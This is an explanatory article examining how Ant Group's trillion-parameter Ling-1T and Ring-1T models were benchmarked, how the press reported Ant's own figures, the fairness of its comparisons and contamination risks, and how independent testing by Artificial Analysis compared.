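# Ant Group's Ling-1T and Ring-1T: how their benchmark claims were received and tested

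## What did Ant release, and what did it claim?

The Chinese financial technology company Ant Group released two large language models, Ling-1T and Ring-1T, in October 2025. Each has about a trillion parameters, a size that few freely downloadable models had reached. In Ant's published test results, the two models matched or beat leading American and Chinese systems in mathematics, coding and logical reasoning. Nearly all the figures that circulated that month came from Ant's own testing.

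Ant is based in Hangzhou and owns the payment service Alipay. The e-commerce group Alibaba owns a third of Ant, according to Bloomberg's *Jack Ma-Backed Ant's Profit Grew 10% After AI, Global Expansion* (2025). Ant's first language model, in 2023, was a financial one, according to Investing.com's *Jack Ma-backed Ant Group releases new AI model to rival DeepSeek, OpenAI* (2025). InclusionAI publishes the newer models. The European Open Source AI Index's *Ling* entry lists it as an organisation within Ant.

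Ant released Ring-1T-preview, an unfinished version of Ring-1T, on 30 September 2025. It announced Ling-1T on 9 October and released the finished Ring-1T in mid-October. The newsletter The Batch, in *Reasoning Without "Thinking"*, called the two October releases concurrent, but on 10 October the business site TMTPost still listed Ring-1T as in development. *Every Step Evolves* (2025), the technical report on Ring-1T by InclusionAI's Ling Team, is dated 22 October, and *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the team's report on the Ling models, is dated 24 October. Journalists covering the launches could therefore draw on Ant's announcements and web pages, but not on the papers that describe the tests. Ant has since released newer versions, including Ling-2.5-1T and Ring-2.5-1T in February 2026 and Ling-3.2-air, which is branded as a smaller model and covered in TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air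 multimodal model under MIT license* (2026).

### One base, two models

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts and that determine what it writes. A conventional ("dense") model uses all of its parameters to produce each token, which is a word or a piece of one. With a trillion parameters, that takes a great deal of computation, so Ant used a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token.

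Ling-1T has 80 layers. The first four are dense, and each of the other 76 contains 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. The eight highest-scoring experts process the token, together with one shared expert that processes every token, and the layer passes on their combined output. Each token therefore uses nine of a layer's 257 experts, or about 3.5%. Some other parts of the model run for every token, so the active share of all parameters is slightly higher, at 51 billion of the trillion, or about 5%. The Ling Team estimates in *Every Activation Boosted* that a dense model would need about seven times the computation to reach the same performance.

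The saving is in computation, not memory, because any expert may be needed for the next token, so whoever runs the model has to keep all trillion parameters loaded. Anyone may download the model, but few people have the hardware to run it at home. The sample instructions in InclusionAI's *Ling-1T*, the model's download page, spread it over four servers and 32 graphics processors.

Ant calls the models open source, though "open weights" is more exact. The parameters are free to download under the MIT licence, which permits commercial use, but Ant did not disclose the training data. Outsiders can therefore run and test Ling-1T, but they cannot rebuild it or search its training text for benchmark questions.

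The Ling Team built both models on Ling-1T-base, which it trained on more than 20 trillion tokens, raising the share of reasoning material from 32% to 46% during training. Their later training differed. Ring-1T is a thinking model, which writes out a long chain of reasoning in a separate stage before its final answer. To make it, the team first trained the base on worked reasoning, nearly half of it mathematical. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, and finished with a round based on human preferences.

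Ling-1T is a non-thinking model, meaning it has no separate reasoning stage. The label is slightly misleading because Ling-1T was also trained on step-by-step reasoning and writes such steps into its answers. On competition mathematics it wrote more than 4,000 tokens per problem, which is several pages. The Batch remarked that this kind of training blurs the line between thinking and non-thinking models, which seems right. The training also makes it harder to choose models for a fair comparison with Ling-1T.

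### How a benchmark score is made

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Ant led both launches with the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students in the United States. It had two papers of 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program extracts the model's final number and compares it with the official answer, so a good method with a slip at the end gets no credit.

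Each of the 30 problems is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a single run can score 70.00% (21 right) or 73.33% (22 right) but nothing in between. A model's output is partly random, and it may solve a problem on one run and miss it on the next, so testers run the whole exam many times and average the scores. The Ling Team used 64 runs for Ring-1T, or 1,920 marked answers. Ring-1T's score of 93.40% means it got about 28 problems right in an average run, and Ling-1T's 70.42% means about 21.

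Averaging 64 runs removes much of the luck of a single run and gives a good estimate of how a model does on these 30 questions. Because there are so few questions, it gives a much rougher estimate of how the model would do on 30 new ones.

### The claims for Ling-1T

In its announcement of 9 October, Ant Group (2025) said that Ling-1T achieved "state-of-the-art" performance on several complex reasoning benchmarks while keeping its output short. As an example, it cited 70.42% accuracy on AIME 2025 with an average of over 4,000 output tokens per problem, a result it called "on par with best-in-class AI models".

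The Ling Team's comparison gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 70.10% on the same exam, OpenAI's GPT-5 59.43%, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus 55.21% and Moonshot's Kimi K2 50.16%. Ling-1T's lead over Gemini is about a tenth of one problem. The rivals ran with thinking switched off or, in Gemini's case, held to a minimal budget of 128 tokens. That is a defensible way to test a non-thinking model, but it means Ling-1T's lead over GPT-5 applies only when GPT-5's thinking is off. With thinking on, GPT-5 scored 94.60% in Ant's own tests of Ring-1T.

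The Batch counted Ling-1T first on 22 of the 31 benchmarks in the launch results, including every one in mathematics and reasoning. Two weeks later, *Every Activation Boosted* reported results on 36 benchmarks, with Ling-1T leading on 23. It no longer led on every mathematics test. On HMMT 2025, another student contest, Ling-1T scored 47.08% against Gemini's 60.73%.

### The claims for Ring-1T

Ring-1T faced opponents with thinking on. The four headline scores in *Every Step Evolves* look like this beside the best rivals in the same table:

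| Test | What it asks | Ring-1T | Best open-weight rival | Best closed rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | Whole-number answers to contest problems | 93.40% | Qwen3-235B, 92.30% | GPT-5, 94.60% |
| HMMT 2025 | Short answers to problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament | 86.72% | DeepSeek-V3.1, 86.10% | GPT-5, 93.30% |
| Codeforces | Programs that solve contest problems and pass a set of tests | 2088 (rating) | DeepSeek-V3.1, 2073 | GPT-5, 1918 |
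| ARC-AGI-1 | Finding the rule behind a coloured-grid puzzle from a few examples, then applying it | 55.94% | Qwen3-235B, 48.12% | GPT-5, 65.70% |

On these figures, Ring-1T was the best open-weight model on all four tests, though GPT-5 scored higher on three. Its lead over other open-weight models was small except on ARC-AGI-1. Codeforces runs programming contests and gives its members ratings like those of chess players. The Ling Team estimated Ring-1T's rating of 2088 from the problems of 14 past contests rather than by entering it in live ones, on a scale with a maximum of 2209.

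The boldest claim concerned the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the world championship for school students. It sets six problems and asks for full written proofs, which makes it a different kind of test from AIME. Working inside AWorld, an InclusionAI framework that coordinates several AI agents, Ring-1T solved Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 on its first attempt. Four complete solutions are worth 28 of 42 points, and the Ling Team described the result as silver-medal level. On Problem 6 the model gave 4048 where the correct answer is 2112. The team's two accounts of Problem 2 do not agree. In the introduction to its report the partial proof belongs to "a single submission" with the rest, while in the results section it came on the third attempt. The four full solutions do not depend on that. Nor was silver the best AI result on that paper: OpenAI researchers had already described an experimental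 model with a gold-medal score to Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*

Ant disclosed some weaknesses that did not reach the headlines. It acknowledged that both models had room to improve at agentic work (multi-step tasks with tools). In its full table, Ring-1T also came last of the five models on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) and Aider (code editing).

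### How the first coverage handled the figures

Ant released its Ling-1T announcement through Business Wire, a paid distribution service, with a notice that the company was solely responsible for the content. News sites that rewrite the announcement tend to drop this notice, so readers then rely on the writer to tell them where the numbers came from.

Two short reports on Ring-1T-preview differed in how they attributed its scores. Both gave it 92.6 on AIME 2025, just under GPT-5's 94.6, and 94.69 on Codeforces, above GPT-5. TechNode, which covers Chinese technology in English, stated these scores as fact and credited only IThome, a Chinese news site, so a reader could easily have assumed the tests were independent. Pandaily's *Ant Group Open-Sources "Ring-1T-preview," a Trillion-Parameter Reasoning Model* (2025) attributed the same numbers to Ant, using the phrases "according to Ant's Bailing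 team" and "Ant claims". Neither outlet explained the Codeforces figure. It is probably a percentile, the share of human competitors the model would outrank, since the Ling Team later gave Ring-1T 97.85 on that measure. It cannot be a rating like the later 2088.

Investing.com, a large financial news site, was more cautious about Ling-1T. It printed no scores and attributed the general claims to a company statement, but it cited "Chinese media reports" for the claim that Ling-1T outperformed DeepSeek and GPT-5 on coding tests. Those reports were almost certainly not an independent source, because the model had been public for about a day and the comparison matches Ant's own.

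Smaller outlets also differed in whether they attributed the results to Ant. At TMTPost, zhangxinyue (2025), in *Ant Group Unveils World's Latest Trillion-Parameter Open-Source Language Model*, introduced the results with "according to benchmark tests" and reported that Ling-1T had surpassed Gemini 2.5 Pro with fewer tokens. The article didn't mention that Gemini was running on minimal thinking, so a reader would assume the comparison was with Gemini at full strength. Digital Watch's *Ant Group launches trillion-parameter AI model Ling-1T* repeated the 70.42% and the "state-of-the-art" label with no attribution. The Batch wrote "in Ant Group's tests" in the body of its article, but its headline stated without qualification that the model outperforms closed competitors. KrASIA's *Ant unveils trillion-parameter AI model* included the attribution "it says", although it is only two sentences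 long.

### Was it the first?

TechNode also called Ring-1T-preview "the first open-source system of its scale". This was wrong about size, because the Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025, as the software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted on his blog. Ant's own paper, *Every Activation Boosted*, describes Kimi K2 as "an open trillion-scale model".

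The licence is a weak defence of the sentence. Ant used the standard MIT licence, while Moonshot modified it for its models, and Willison considers the result "not quite open source". But anyone that strict about the term would also want to see the training data, and Ant's model would not qualify by that standard either.

Ant Group had claimed something narrower, that Ring-1T-preview was the first open-source trillion-parameter *thinking* model. Pandaily kept the qualifier and attributed the claim to the announcement. Kimi K2, the obvious competitor, does not contradict this claim, because its July version was a non-thinking model and Moonshot did not release Kimi K2 Thinking until November, about five weeks after Ant's preview.

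## How sound were Ant's own comparisons?

A developer that tests its own model chooses the benchmarks, the rival models, the settings those rivals run on and which results to report. Even an honest developer can make these choices in ways that favor its own model, because a team tends to test the skills it has been working on and knows how to get better results from its own model than from others. Separately, if the training data contains test questions or close copies of them, which is known as contamination, a model can score well by recalling answers instead of working them out, and its developer may not know.

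Ant accepts part of this, writing on the model's download page (inclusionAI's *Ring-1T*) that rigorous decontamination for older benchmarks "remains a significant challenge in the industry". Outsiders cannot search Ant's training data, but they can check much else from the details in the two technical reports.

### The mix of tests for Ling-1T

The Batch used Ant's own test results to count 22 first places for Ling-1T and 29 finishes in the top two. The newsletter's one reservation, in *Reasoning Without "Thinking"*, was that Ant had published results for only one agentic benchmark and admitted that performance in that area was limited.

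The reservation matters because the mix of tests largely decides a count of wins. Of the 36 tests in *Every Activation Boosted*, 14 cover mathematics and reasoning, and Ling-1T led 12 of those. It led 11 of the other 22, including only two of the seven on general and specialist knowledge. The only agentic test was BFCL v3, which checks whether a model calls the right software function with the right inputs. Kimi K2 won it with 71.05% to Ling-1T's 69.64%. The Ling Team describes Kimi K2 as a model built mainly for agentic work, so a table with more agentic tests and fewer mathematical ones might well have had a different winner.

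Ling-1T's widest margin in mathematics was on OptMATH, where it scored 57.68% against Gemini 2.5 Pro's 42.77%. The test measures how well models turn practical planning problems into equations, and the team's fine-tuning data included operations research, production planning and supply chains. Training a model for work that Ant's customers need is reasonable, but it means the test suited Ling-1T better than it suited a general-purpose rival.

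### Is "non-thinking" a fair class?

The AIME 2025 result that Ant led its announcement with is a statistical tie. All the AIME scores in the comparison correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 1,920, which suggests 64 runs of 30 problems, as for Ring-1T. On that basis, Ling-1T got 1,352 answers right and Gemini 1,346. Ling-1T's lead was 0.32 percentage points, but the standard error (the typical size of chance variation in a score) for a model that gets 70% of 1,920 answers right can be as large as √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,920), or about one point.

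The tie with Gemini is less impressive because the two models worked under different conditions. The gap between Ling-1T's 4,000 tokens per problem and Gemini's 128 is smaller than it looks, since the limit applied only to Gemini's separate thinking stage. Gemini could still write out steps in its answer, as Ling-1T does. But Gemini was trained to do its hard reasoning in the thinking stage, and Ant's limit left little room for that.

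Ling-1T's training did the reverse. During fine-tuning, the team taught the model two modes: an instant reply, and a long chain of reasoning between markers that open and close a thinking section. Reinforcement learning then started from the instant mode. The model wrote several answers to each question, and the team scored each answer roughly as follows:

- A correct final answer earned 1 point.
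- A visible thinking marker cost 0.5 points.
- Among correct answers, the shortest earned 0.5α and the longest lost 0.5α, where α is a weight that the team made smaller for harder tasks.

On a hard contest problem, then, α is small and long working is barely penalized, while the thinking marker carries a penalty equal to half the reward for a right answer. A model trained this way learns to reason at length without the marker. "Non-thinking" accurately describes Ling-1T's output format but is a poor guide to how much reasoning the model does.

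Ant answers this objection with a plot of accuracy against average answer length on AIME 2025, covering Ling-1T and five rivals. The team argues that Ling-1T extends the "Pareto frontier", the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and brevity. This claim is weaker than it sounds because the most accurate model is always on the frontier, however long its answers are, and Ling-1T is the most accurate by those 0.32 points.

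The plot also has only one point per model. In Ant's tests of Ring-1T, Gemini scored 88.00% on the same exam with its thinking on, 18 points more than it scored with a 128-token budget. A fair test would run Gemini at several budgets between 128 tokens and its normal one, to find its score when it writes about as much as Ling-1T. Without that, the plot can't show that Ling-1T reasons more efficiently than Gemini. It is decent evidence for Ling-1T over DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2 with thinking off, which trailed by 15 and 20 points, though it's unclear how much of that gap comes from longer answers.

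### Where Ring-1T led and where it trailed

The comparison in *Every Step Evolves* is fairer, since it includes only models that could think. Where a rival's developer had published an official score, Ant also favoured the rival by reporting the higher of that score and the one from its own reproduction. This probably makes some of Ring-1T's leads look smaller than they would if Ant had used only its own results. Ant ran open-weight rivals on their official settings and closed ones on the settings their vendors recommend.

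Those leads were small anyway. In mathematics, Ring-1T beat the best open-weight rival by 1.10 points on AIME 2025 (a third of a problem), by 0.62 on HMMT 2025 and by 0.11 on Omni-MATH, a larger set of Olympiad-style problems. It lost to Qwen3-235B by 0.96 on CNMO 2024, which is drawn from a Chinese contest. AIME 2025 was also barely useful for ranking top models by then, because others had already scored 100% on both it and HMMT 2025, as the Ling Team notes in its introduction.

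Ring-1T is the best open-weight model in ten of the full table's 28 rows and the best overall in three. It is first or second in 13 rows and last in six. On Aider it scored 78.57%, while every rival scored at least 88%. It trailed the next-lowest model by 2.4 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 3.9 points on MMLU-Pro. The Batch wrote that Ring-1T came second on almost every benchmark, but it was presumably going by the shorter set of results at launch.

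Ring-1T scored below Ling-1T on some tests that both reports include. On MMLU-Pro it got 80.54% to Ling-1T's 82.04%, and on MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations, 50.92% to 58.24%. The two models share a base, so unless the test settings differed, the extra reasoning training seems to have made Ring-1T worse at some other tasks. Ant deserves credit for publishing these scores. They limit the claim of "best open-weight model" to contest problems, and even there Ant compared Ring-1T with only two other open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B. The team names GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, as a valuable contribution to open AI, but left it out of the table.

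### The home-made Codeforces rating

Codeforces was the only one of Ring-1T's four headline tests on which it beat GPT-5. The Ling Team estimated ratings using only past contests from Division 2, which is for mid-level competitors. Experts wrote test cases for the problems, and the team calculated the rating expected of a human with the same results. The estimate could not exceed 2209, because even a perfect score on Division 2 problems is little evidence of how a model would do on harder ones.

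| Model | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces rating | Codeforces percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring-1T | 78.30% | 2088 | 97.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.33% | 2073 | 97.76 |
| Qwen3-235B | 75.72% | 2055 | 97.55 |
| GPT-5 | 80.60% | 1918 | 86.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.65% | 1837 | 93.47 |

Ring-1T leads DeepSeek by 15 rating points. In the Elo system, on which Codeforces bases its ratings, a player with that lead should win about 52% of the time.

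GPT-5's rating is 81 points above Gemini's, but its percentile is seven points lower, when a higher rating should mean a higher percentile. This could be a misprint, or it could result from averaging. If the team calculated a rating and a percentile for each contest and then averaged them, a few very bad contests could lower GPT-5's percentile much more than its rating. That would raise a different concern, because a model that usually does well but occasionally scores almost nothing may be running into a technical fault, such as a timeout or an answer in the wrong format.

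The Ling-1T comparison gives some support to the idea of a fault. GPT-5 with thinking off is level with DeepSeek and Kimi K2 on LiveCodeBench, another test of contest programming, but its Codeforces rating is 1120 against their 1582 and 1574. In the Ring-1T table, GPT-5 ranks first of the five models on both LiveCodeBench and Aider but fourth on Codeforces. The same unexplained dip in both tables is reason enough to set aside Ring-1T's win over GPT-5 on Codeforces.

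### What the training data can and cannot show

The Ling Team says it removed test questions from Ring-1T's fine-tuning data by looking for exact text matches with known benchmarks and for matching hashes, which are short codes computed from a text. Both methods catch word-for-word copies but miss problems that have been translated or had their variables renamed. On the download page, inclusionAI also claims to have filtered by meaning at every stage of training, which should catch some of those, but it doesn't say how this worked or how much it removed.

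A result from a smaller model shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether benchmark problems leaked into the training data. The team trained two versions of the base model for Ling-mini-2.0, one with worked reasoning in the later training data and one without. Adding the reasoning raised the AIME 2025 score from 2.08% to 43.75%. Leaked problems could explain a jump that large, but the LiveCodeBench score also rose, from 13.71% to 34.47%, and the model more likely learned to write out its steps before answering. Nobody can rule out some leakage without seeing the data.

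Leakage aside, the team had already used AIME 2025 during development. It tracked scores on the exam while comparing training methods for Ling 2.0, and used it again to show that IcePop, its technique for stabilising reinforcement learning, beat an alternative. When a team keeps the methods that do best on 30 particular questions, its final score on those questions tends to be slightly inflated.

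Ring-1T's one large lead over open rivals was on ARC-AGI-1 (7.8 points), and its reinforcement-learning data included puzzles of the same kind. The team drew on a published program by Michael Hodel that generates new examples of ARC puzzles. This is allowed, and ARC's makers publish a training set for people to train on. But the benchmark is meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar puzzles, and training on the format makes them less unfamiliar. It is not known whether DeepSeek and Qwen had similar training, so the lead may reflect preparation more than general ability.

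Ring-1T's score also suggests that Ant used ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set, whose answers have been online since 2019. The score of 55.94% corresponds to 895 right answers out of 1,600, or four runs through 400 puzzles. The public set has 400 puzzles, while the hidden sets have 100 each. No whole number of right answers out of 1,600 gives GPT-5's 65.70%, which probably came from a published result, possibly on different puzzles.

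For general conversation, the team trained on two public collections of human preferences from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbot answers. Ring-1T then did well on ArenaHard v2, which comes from the same source. Similar training data does not guarantee a high score, however. The team also trained on two datasets for following precise instructions, one of them modelled on the IFEval benchmark, and Ring-1T still came last of the five models on IFEval.

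The best way to address worries about contamination is to use a test that did not exist when the developer gathered its data. Ant tested the models on problems from the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, held in September, and allowed each model three attempts per problem. GPT-5 solved six of the 12 problems, Ring-1T five and Gemini 2.5 Pro three. The sample is small, but the models rank in the same order as on AIME 2025. The contest is also better evidence of programming ability than the Codeforces rating, and GPT-5 did better on it than Ring-1T.

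### The Olympiad result

Ant's other fresh test was the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The silver threshold was 28 points, exactly the score for four perfect solutions, so the claim of a silver-medal result holds only if a strict marker would have given all four full marks.

*Every Step Evolves* includes one of the four proofs in full, for Problem 1, and that proof has a gap. The problem asks how many of n lines that together cover a triangular grid of points can be "sunny", meaning not horizontal, vertical or parallel to the line x + y = 0. Ring-1T's answer of 0, 1 or 3 is correct. To rule out other numbers, its proof assumes that the non-sunny lines cover as many points as possible, then shows that the sunny lines cannot cover all the rest. It does not deal with arrangements in which the non-sunny lines cover fewer points.

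With four lines, two of them sunny, the ordinary lines might be the bottom two rows of the grid. Three points then remain, and a sunny line can pass through only one of them, as the proof assumes. If the ordinary lines are instead the first and third rows from the bottom, four points remain and a sunny line can pass through two. Two sunny lines still can't cover all four, but the proof doesn't explain why. A marker could well deduct points for this omission, and losing even one point would have lowered the result to bronze.

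Partial credit on Problem 2 would leave a margin only if the near-complete proof was in the first submission. According to both the download page and the report's results section, that proof came on the third attempt, so a strict single submission would have no points to spare.

The Ling Team does not name anyone who graded the proofs. ByteDance's Seed Prover also solved four problems from the same Olympiad, but ByteDance Seed reported that the Olympiad itself had certified its score of 30 points. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, Alicia-Ross asked Ant in *Are IMO results reliable?* whether professionals had evaluated the proofs by Ring-2.5-1T, Ring-1T's 2026 successor. Alicia-Ross cited doubts from a GitHub user, described in the post as a silver medallist at the 2017 Olympiad. Ant's representative answered that several gold medallists from the Chinese national olympiad had cross-checked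 the results. The exchange does not establish who checked Ring-1T's proofs.

It is also unclear how much of the result is due to Ring-1T itself, because it worked inside the AWorld framework, and such frameworks can help a great deal. Huang and Yang's *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a system in which a model repeatedly checks and repairs its own proofs. With that system, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each reached gold-medal level on the same Olympiad. Ring-1T's silver inside AWorld therefore doesn't show that it was ahead of those models.

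Stronger models did better even when the framework stayed roughly the same, though. Ant ran three of its models through AWorld, and inclusionAI's *Ring-1T-preview, Deep Thinking, No Waiting* reports some of the results. The much smaller Ring-flash-2.0 solved only Problem 3, and needed three attempts. Ring-1T-preview solved Problem 3 on its first attempt and got partway on four others. The finished Ring-1T solved four problems.

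The Olympiad took place in July, three months before Ant released Ring-1T, so solutions were online while training continued. Ring-1T's error on Problem 6 is mild evidence that it had not memorised them. A model that had absorbed the published solution would probably have got the problem right, but Ring-1T gave the same wrong answer as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the one that the most obvious arrangement gives. Problem 6 was also the only hard problem that year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the Olympiad usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, going by the difficulty ratings of the US team coach Evan Chen. Solving four of the other five was therefore easier in 2025 than it would have been in most years.

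### The weaknesses Ant admitted

Ant disclosed several faults. Ring-1T sometimes confuses its identity, mixes languages within an answer and repeats itself. The Ling Team blames the first two on impure data and on training that did too little to keep the model consistent. The identity confusion may simply be because inclusionAI chose to skip identity training for the preview so that users could name the model themselves. Ling-1T has similar trouble with its role and occasionally fails to follow instructions. Both models use a form of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones) that needs a lot of computing resources to generate long answers, which is a drawback in a model that writes long chains of reasoning.

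Of the weaknesses Ant admits, tool use matters most in practice. Ling-1T's download page lists multi-turn interaction, long-term memory and tool use as areas for improvement, and the Ling Team says it optimised Ring-1T for reasoning in natural language and left its agentic skills underdeveloped. Yet on BFCL v3, the only agentic test in the Ring-1T table, Ring-1T came second of five models and beat GPT-5 by more than 11 points. If Ant is right about the weakness, the test leaves out much of what agentic work requires.

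## What did independent testers find?

Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking organisation, had tested both models by late November 2025, and it later revised some of Ring-1T's scores. On the five tests that both it and Ant had run, Ling-1T scored about as high as Ant had reported, or higher. Ring-1T matched Ant's figures on two of the five and fell short on the other three. Both models did badly at multi-step work with tools, which Ant's one agentic benchmark had barely tested.

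Artificial Analysis has since marked both models as deprecated, and the scores below come from two sites that republish its data. LLMBase's *Ling-1T vs Ring-1T* listed ten scores for each model on 26 November 2025. Its labels are unreliable (it describes a test of reasoning over long documents as "Code review capability"), but the numbers look sound because each model's ten scores average to the overall index value on the same page. Opper, a service that gives developers access to many models, lists nine of those tests on its page for Inclusion AI's Ling-1T. In November 2026, seven of the nine scores still matched LLMBase's to the nearest whole number.

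### How Artificial Analysis runs its tests

Artificial Analysis runs every model itself, with the same prompts and marking. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, models get plain instructions with no worked examples. For AIME 2025, the instructions are to solve the problem step by step and put the answer in a box. A script marks the answer, with a language model as backup, and the score is the average of ten runs through the 30 problems.

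Non-thinking models run at temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from their choice of words, and may write up to 16,384 tokens. Thinking models run at temperature 0.6, unless their developer recommends another value, and may write as many tokens as the developer allows.

Testing all models under the same rules prevents a developer from choosing its rivals' settings, which was a problem with Ant's comparison of Ling-1T and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it doesn't determine which models belong in the same class. Artificial Analysis' *Ling-1T Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis* lists Ling-1T as a non-reasoning model, so comparing it only with the site's other non-reasoning models would repeat much of the unfairness in Ant's own table.

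### Ant's scores beside the outside ones

| Test | Ling-1T, Ant | Ling-1T, Artificial Analysis | Ring-1T, Ant | Ring-1T, Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.42% | 71.3% | 93.40% | 89.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 82.04% | 82.2% | 80.54% | 80.6% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.98% | 71.9% | 78.63% | 77.4% (at first 59.5%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 7.60% | 7.2% | 16.03% | 10.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.68% | 67.7% | 78.30% | 64.3% |

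An independent test closely reproduced the AIME score that Ant put at the centre of Ling-1T's launch, with a difference of about a quarter of one problem. The limit of 16,384 tokens probably did not lower the score much, since Ling-1T's answers averaged about a quarter of that length.

The gaps of about a point on GPQA-Diamond are ordinary. The test has 198 questions, so one point is about two questions. Epoch AI's own GPQA-Diamond scores were 1.6 points lower than the developer's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 lower for Qwen 3 and 2.7 higher for a version of Mistral Large. None of these differences was larger than the standard error.

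On these five tests, then, Ant did not inflate Ling-1T's scores. But the matching scores do not rule out that AIME problems leaked into the training data, because the model would then reproduce the answers in an outside test as well as in Ant's. They also do not support Ant's claim that Ling-1T narrowly beat Gemini, which depended on how Ant ran Gemini.

### Where Ring-1T fell short

Ant and Artificial Analysis used the same 30 AIME 2025 problems, so their scores are directly comparable. In Artificial Analysis' runs, Ring-1T got 268 of 300 answers right, about 1.2 fewer problems per exam than in Ant's. The gap of 4.1 percentage points is a little over twice its standard error, so chance alone probably doesn't explain it. Ring-1T still did very well on this exam, but Artificial Analysis' *AIME 2025 Benchmark* lists a score of 98.7% for GPT-5 Codex, which OpenAI had released a month before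 Ring-1T.

Ring-1T's gap is proportionally larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from experts in many fields. Artificial Analysis scored it 5.8 points below Ant's figure, a difference of about 126 of the 2,158 text-only questions it used. Ant presumably left out the picture questions too, since neither of its models can take images. Ling-1T's scores from Ant and Artificial Analysis differ by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the two used similar questions and marking. Ring-1T's shortfall is therefore hard to attribute to a different exam.

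The LiveCodeBench results are the most puzzling. The benchmark's makers keep adding problems from programming contests, so a score depends on which months the tester picks. Ant used problems from August 2024 to May 2025 for both models. Artificial Analysis gives no dates for its own set, and it leaves out the system prompts that the benchmark's makers use. Its version seems to have been easier for Ling-1T, which scored six points higher than in Ant's test, but Ring-1T scored 14 points lower.

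In Ant's tests, Ring-1T led Ling-1T by almost 17 points on LiveCodeBench, but in the outside tests it trailed by more than three. Different problems would normally move both models' scores in the same direction and are unlikely to reverse a lead that large, so something about how Ring-1T ran probably differed too.

Token limits may explain why the outside scores are lower on three tests but agree with Ant's on two. *Every Step Evolves* reports that Ant allowed Ring-1T 128K tokens on those three tests and 32K on the other two. If the version that Artificial Analysis tested cut long reasoning short, scores would fall mainly on the three tests with the higher limit. However, Artificial Analysis says it lets thinking models write as much as their developers allow, and checking this hypothesis would require the answer lengths from its runs.

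Epoch AI has had the same difficulty with other models, finding that testers often don't report the prompt and temperature they used, which makes it hard to trace why two scores differ. Ring-1T's AIME result is a modest shortfall on identical questions, and its shortfall on Humanity's Last Exam is probably real too. The LiveCodeBench gap shouldn't count as a failed replication until someone outside Ant runs Ring-1T on Ant's set of problems. Even so, 64.3% was far behind the leaders on Artificial Analysis' *LiveCodeBench Benchmark Leaderboard*, which lists Gemini 3 Pro Preview, from November 2025, at 91.7% and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, an open-weight model from December 2025, at 89.6%.

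Artificial Analysis could check only one of Ring-1T's four headline scores, the one for AIME, because its test suite did not include HMMT 2025, ARC-AGI-1 or a Codeforces rating.

### Work with tools

The outside results bear out the weakness at tool use that Ant had admitted, despite Ring-1T's good score on BFCL v3.

Artificial Analysis used two agentic tests at the time. In the first, τ²-Bench Telecom, the model acts as a support agent for a phone company while a second language model plays the customer. Both must act to fix the fault, so the model has to guide the customer as well as use its own tools. After at most 100 steps, the test checks the outcome, such as whether the customer's mobile data now works. Each model attempts each of the 114 tasks three times. Ling-1T succeeded in 32.7% of its attempts and Ring-1T in 26.3%.

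Terminal-Bench Hard gives the model a command line and a task, such as installing Windows XP, modernising a COBOL program or playing the text adventure Zork. The model gets up to 100 rounds of reading the screen and planning its next commands, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every check. Ling-1T scored 9.9%, or 14 successes in 141 attempts, and Ring-1T scored 6.4%, or nine successes in 141. These are too few successes to say that one model was better than the other.

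Ring-1T scored 68.82% on BFCL v3 but 26.3% on Telecom, probably in large part because BFCL v3 mostly checks whether function calls are correct. On Telecom, a model can make many correct calls and still fail by misdiagnosing the fault or giving the customer bad instructions.

These tests were hard in 2025, and Ant's models were not the only ones to score low on them. But LLMBase's *Ring-2.6-1T* reports that Ant's Ring-2.6-1T scored 92.4% on Telecom the following year, so a model of this size could do well on it. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench Hard Benchmark* now lists GPT-5.6 Sol's 65.9% as the best result on that test. GPT-5.6 Sol is a 2026 model, so its score gives a sense of the scale but doesn't show what Ant's rivals could do in October 2025.

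### The scores that changed

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index was a plain average of ten tests. Besides the five in the table and the two agentic ones, it covered scientific programming, instruction-following and reasoning over long documents. Ling-1T scored 44.8 and Ring-1T 41.8, so LLMBase labelled Ling-1T, the non-thinking model, the more intelligent.

Ring-1T ranked below Ling-1T only because of two odd results, so the ranking doesn't show that Ant's extra reasoning training made the model worse overall. Ring-1T scored 59.5% on GPQA-Diamond, 12 points below Ling-1T and 19 below Ant's figure. It also scored 0.0% on AA-LCR, a set of 100 questions about collections of documents about 100,000 tokens long, where Ling-1T scored 34.7%.

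By 4 June 2026, LLMBase's page for inclusionAI's Ring-1T listed scores of 77.4% on GPQA-Diamond and 45.7% on AA-LCR. With these revised scores, Ring-1T's old ten-test average rises to 48.2, compared with about 45 for Ling-1T. Replacing the earlier zero alone would have put Ring-1T ahead.

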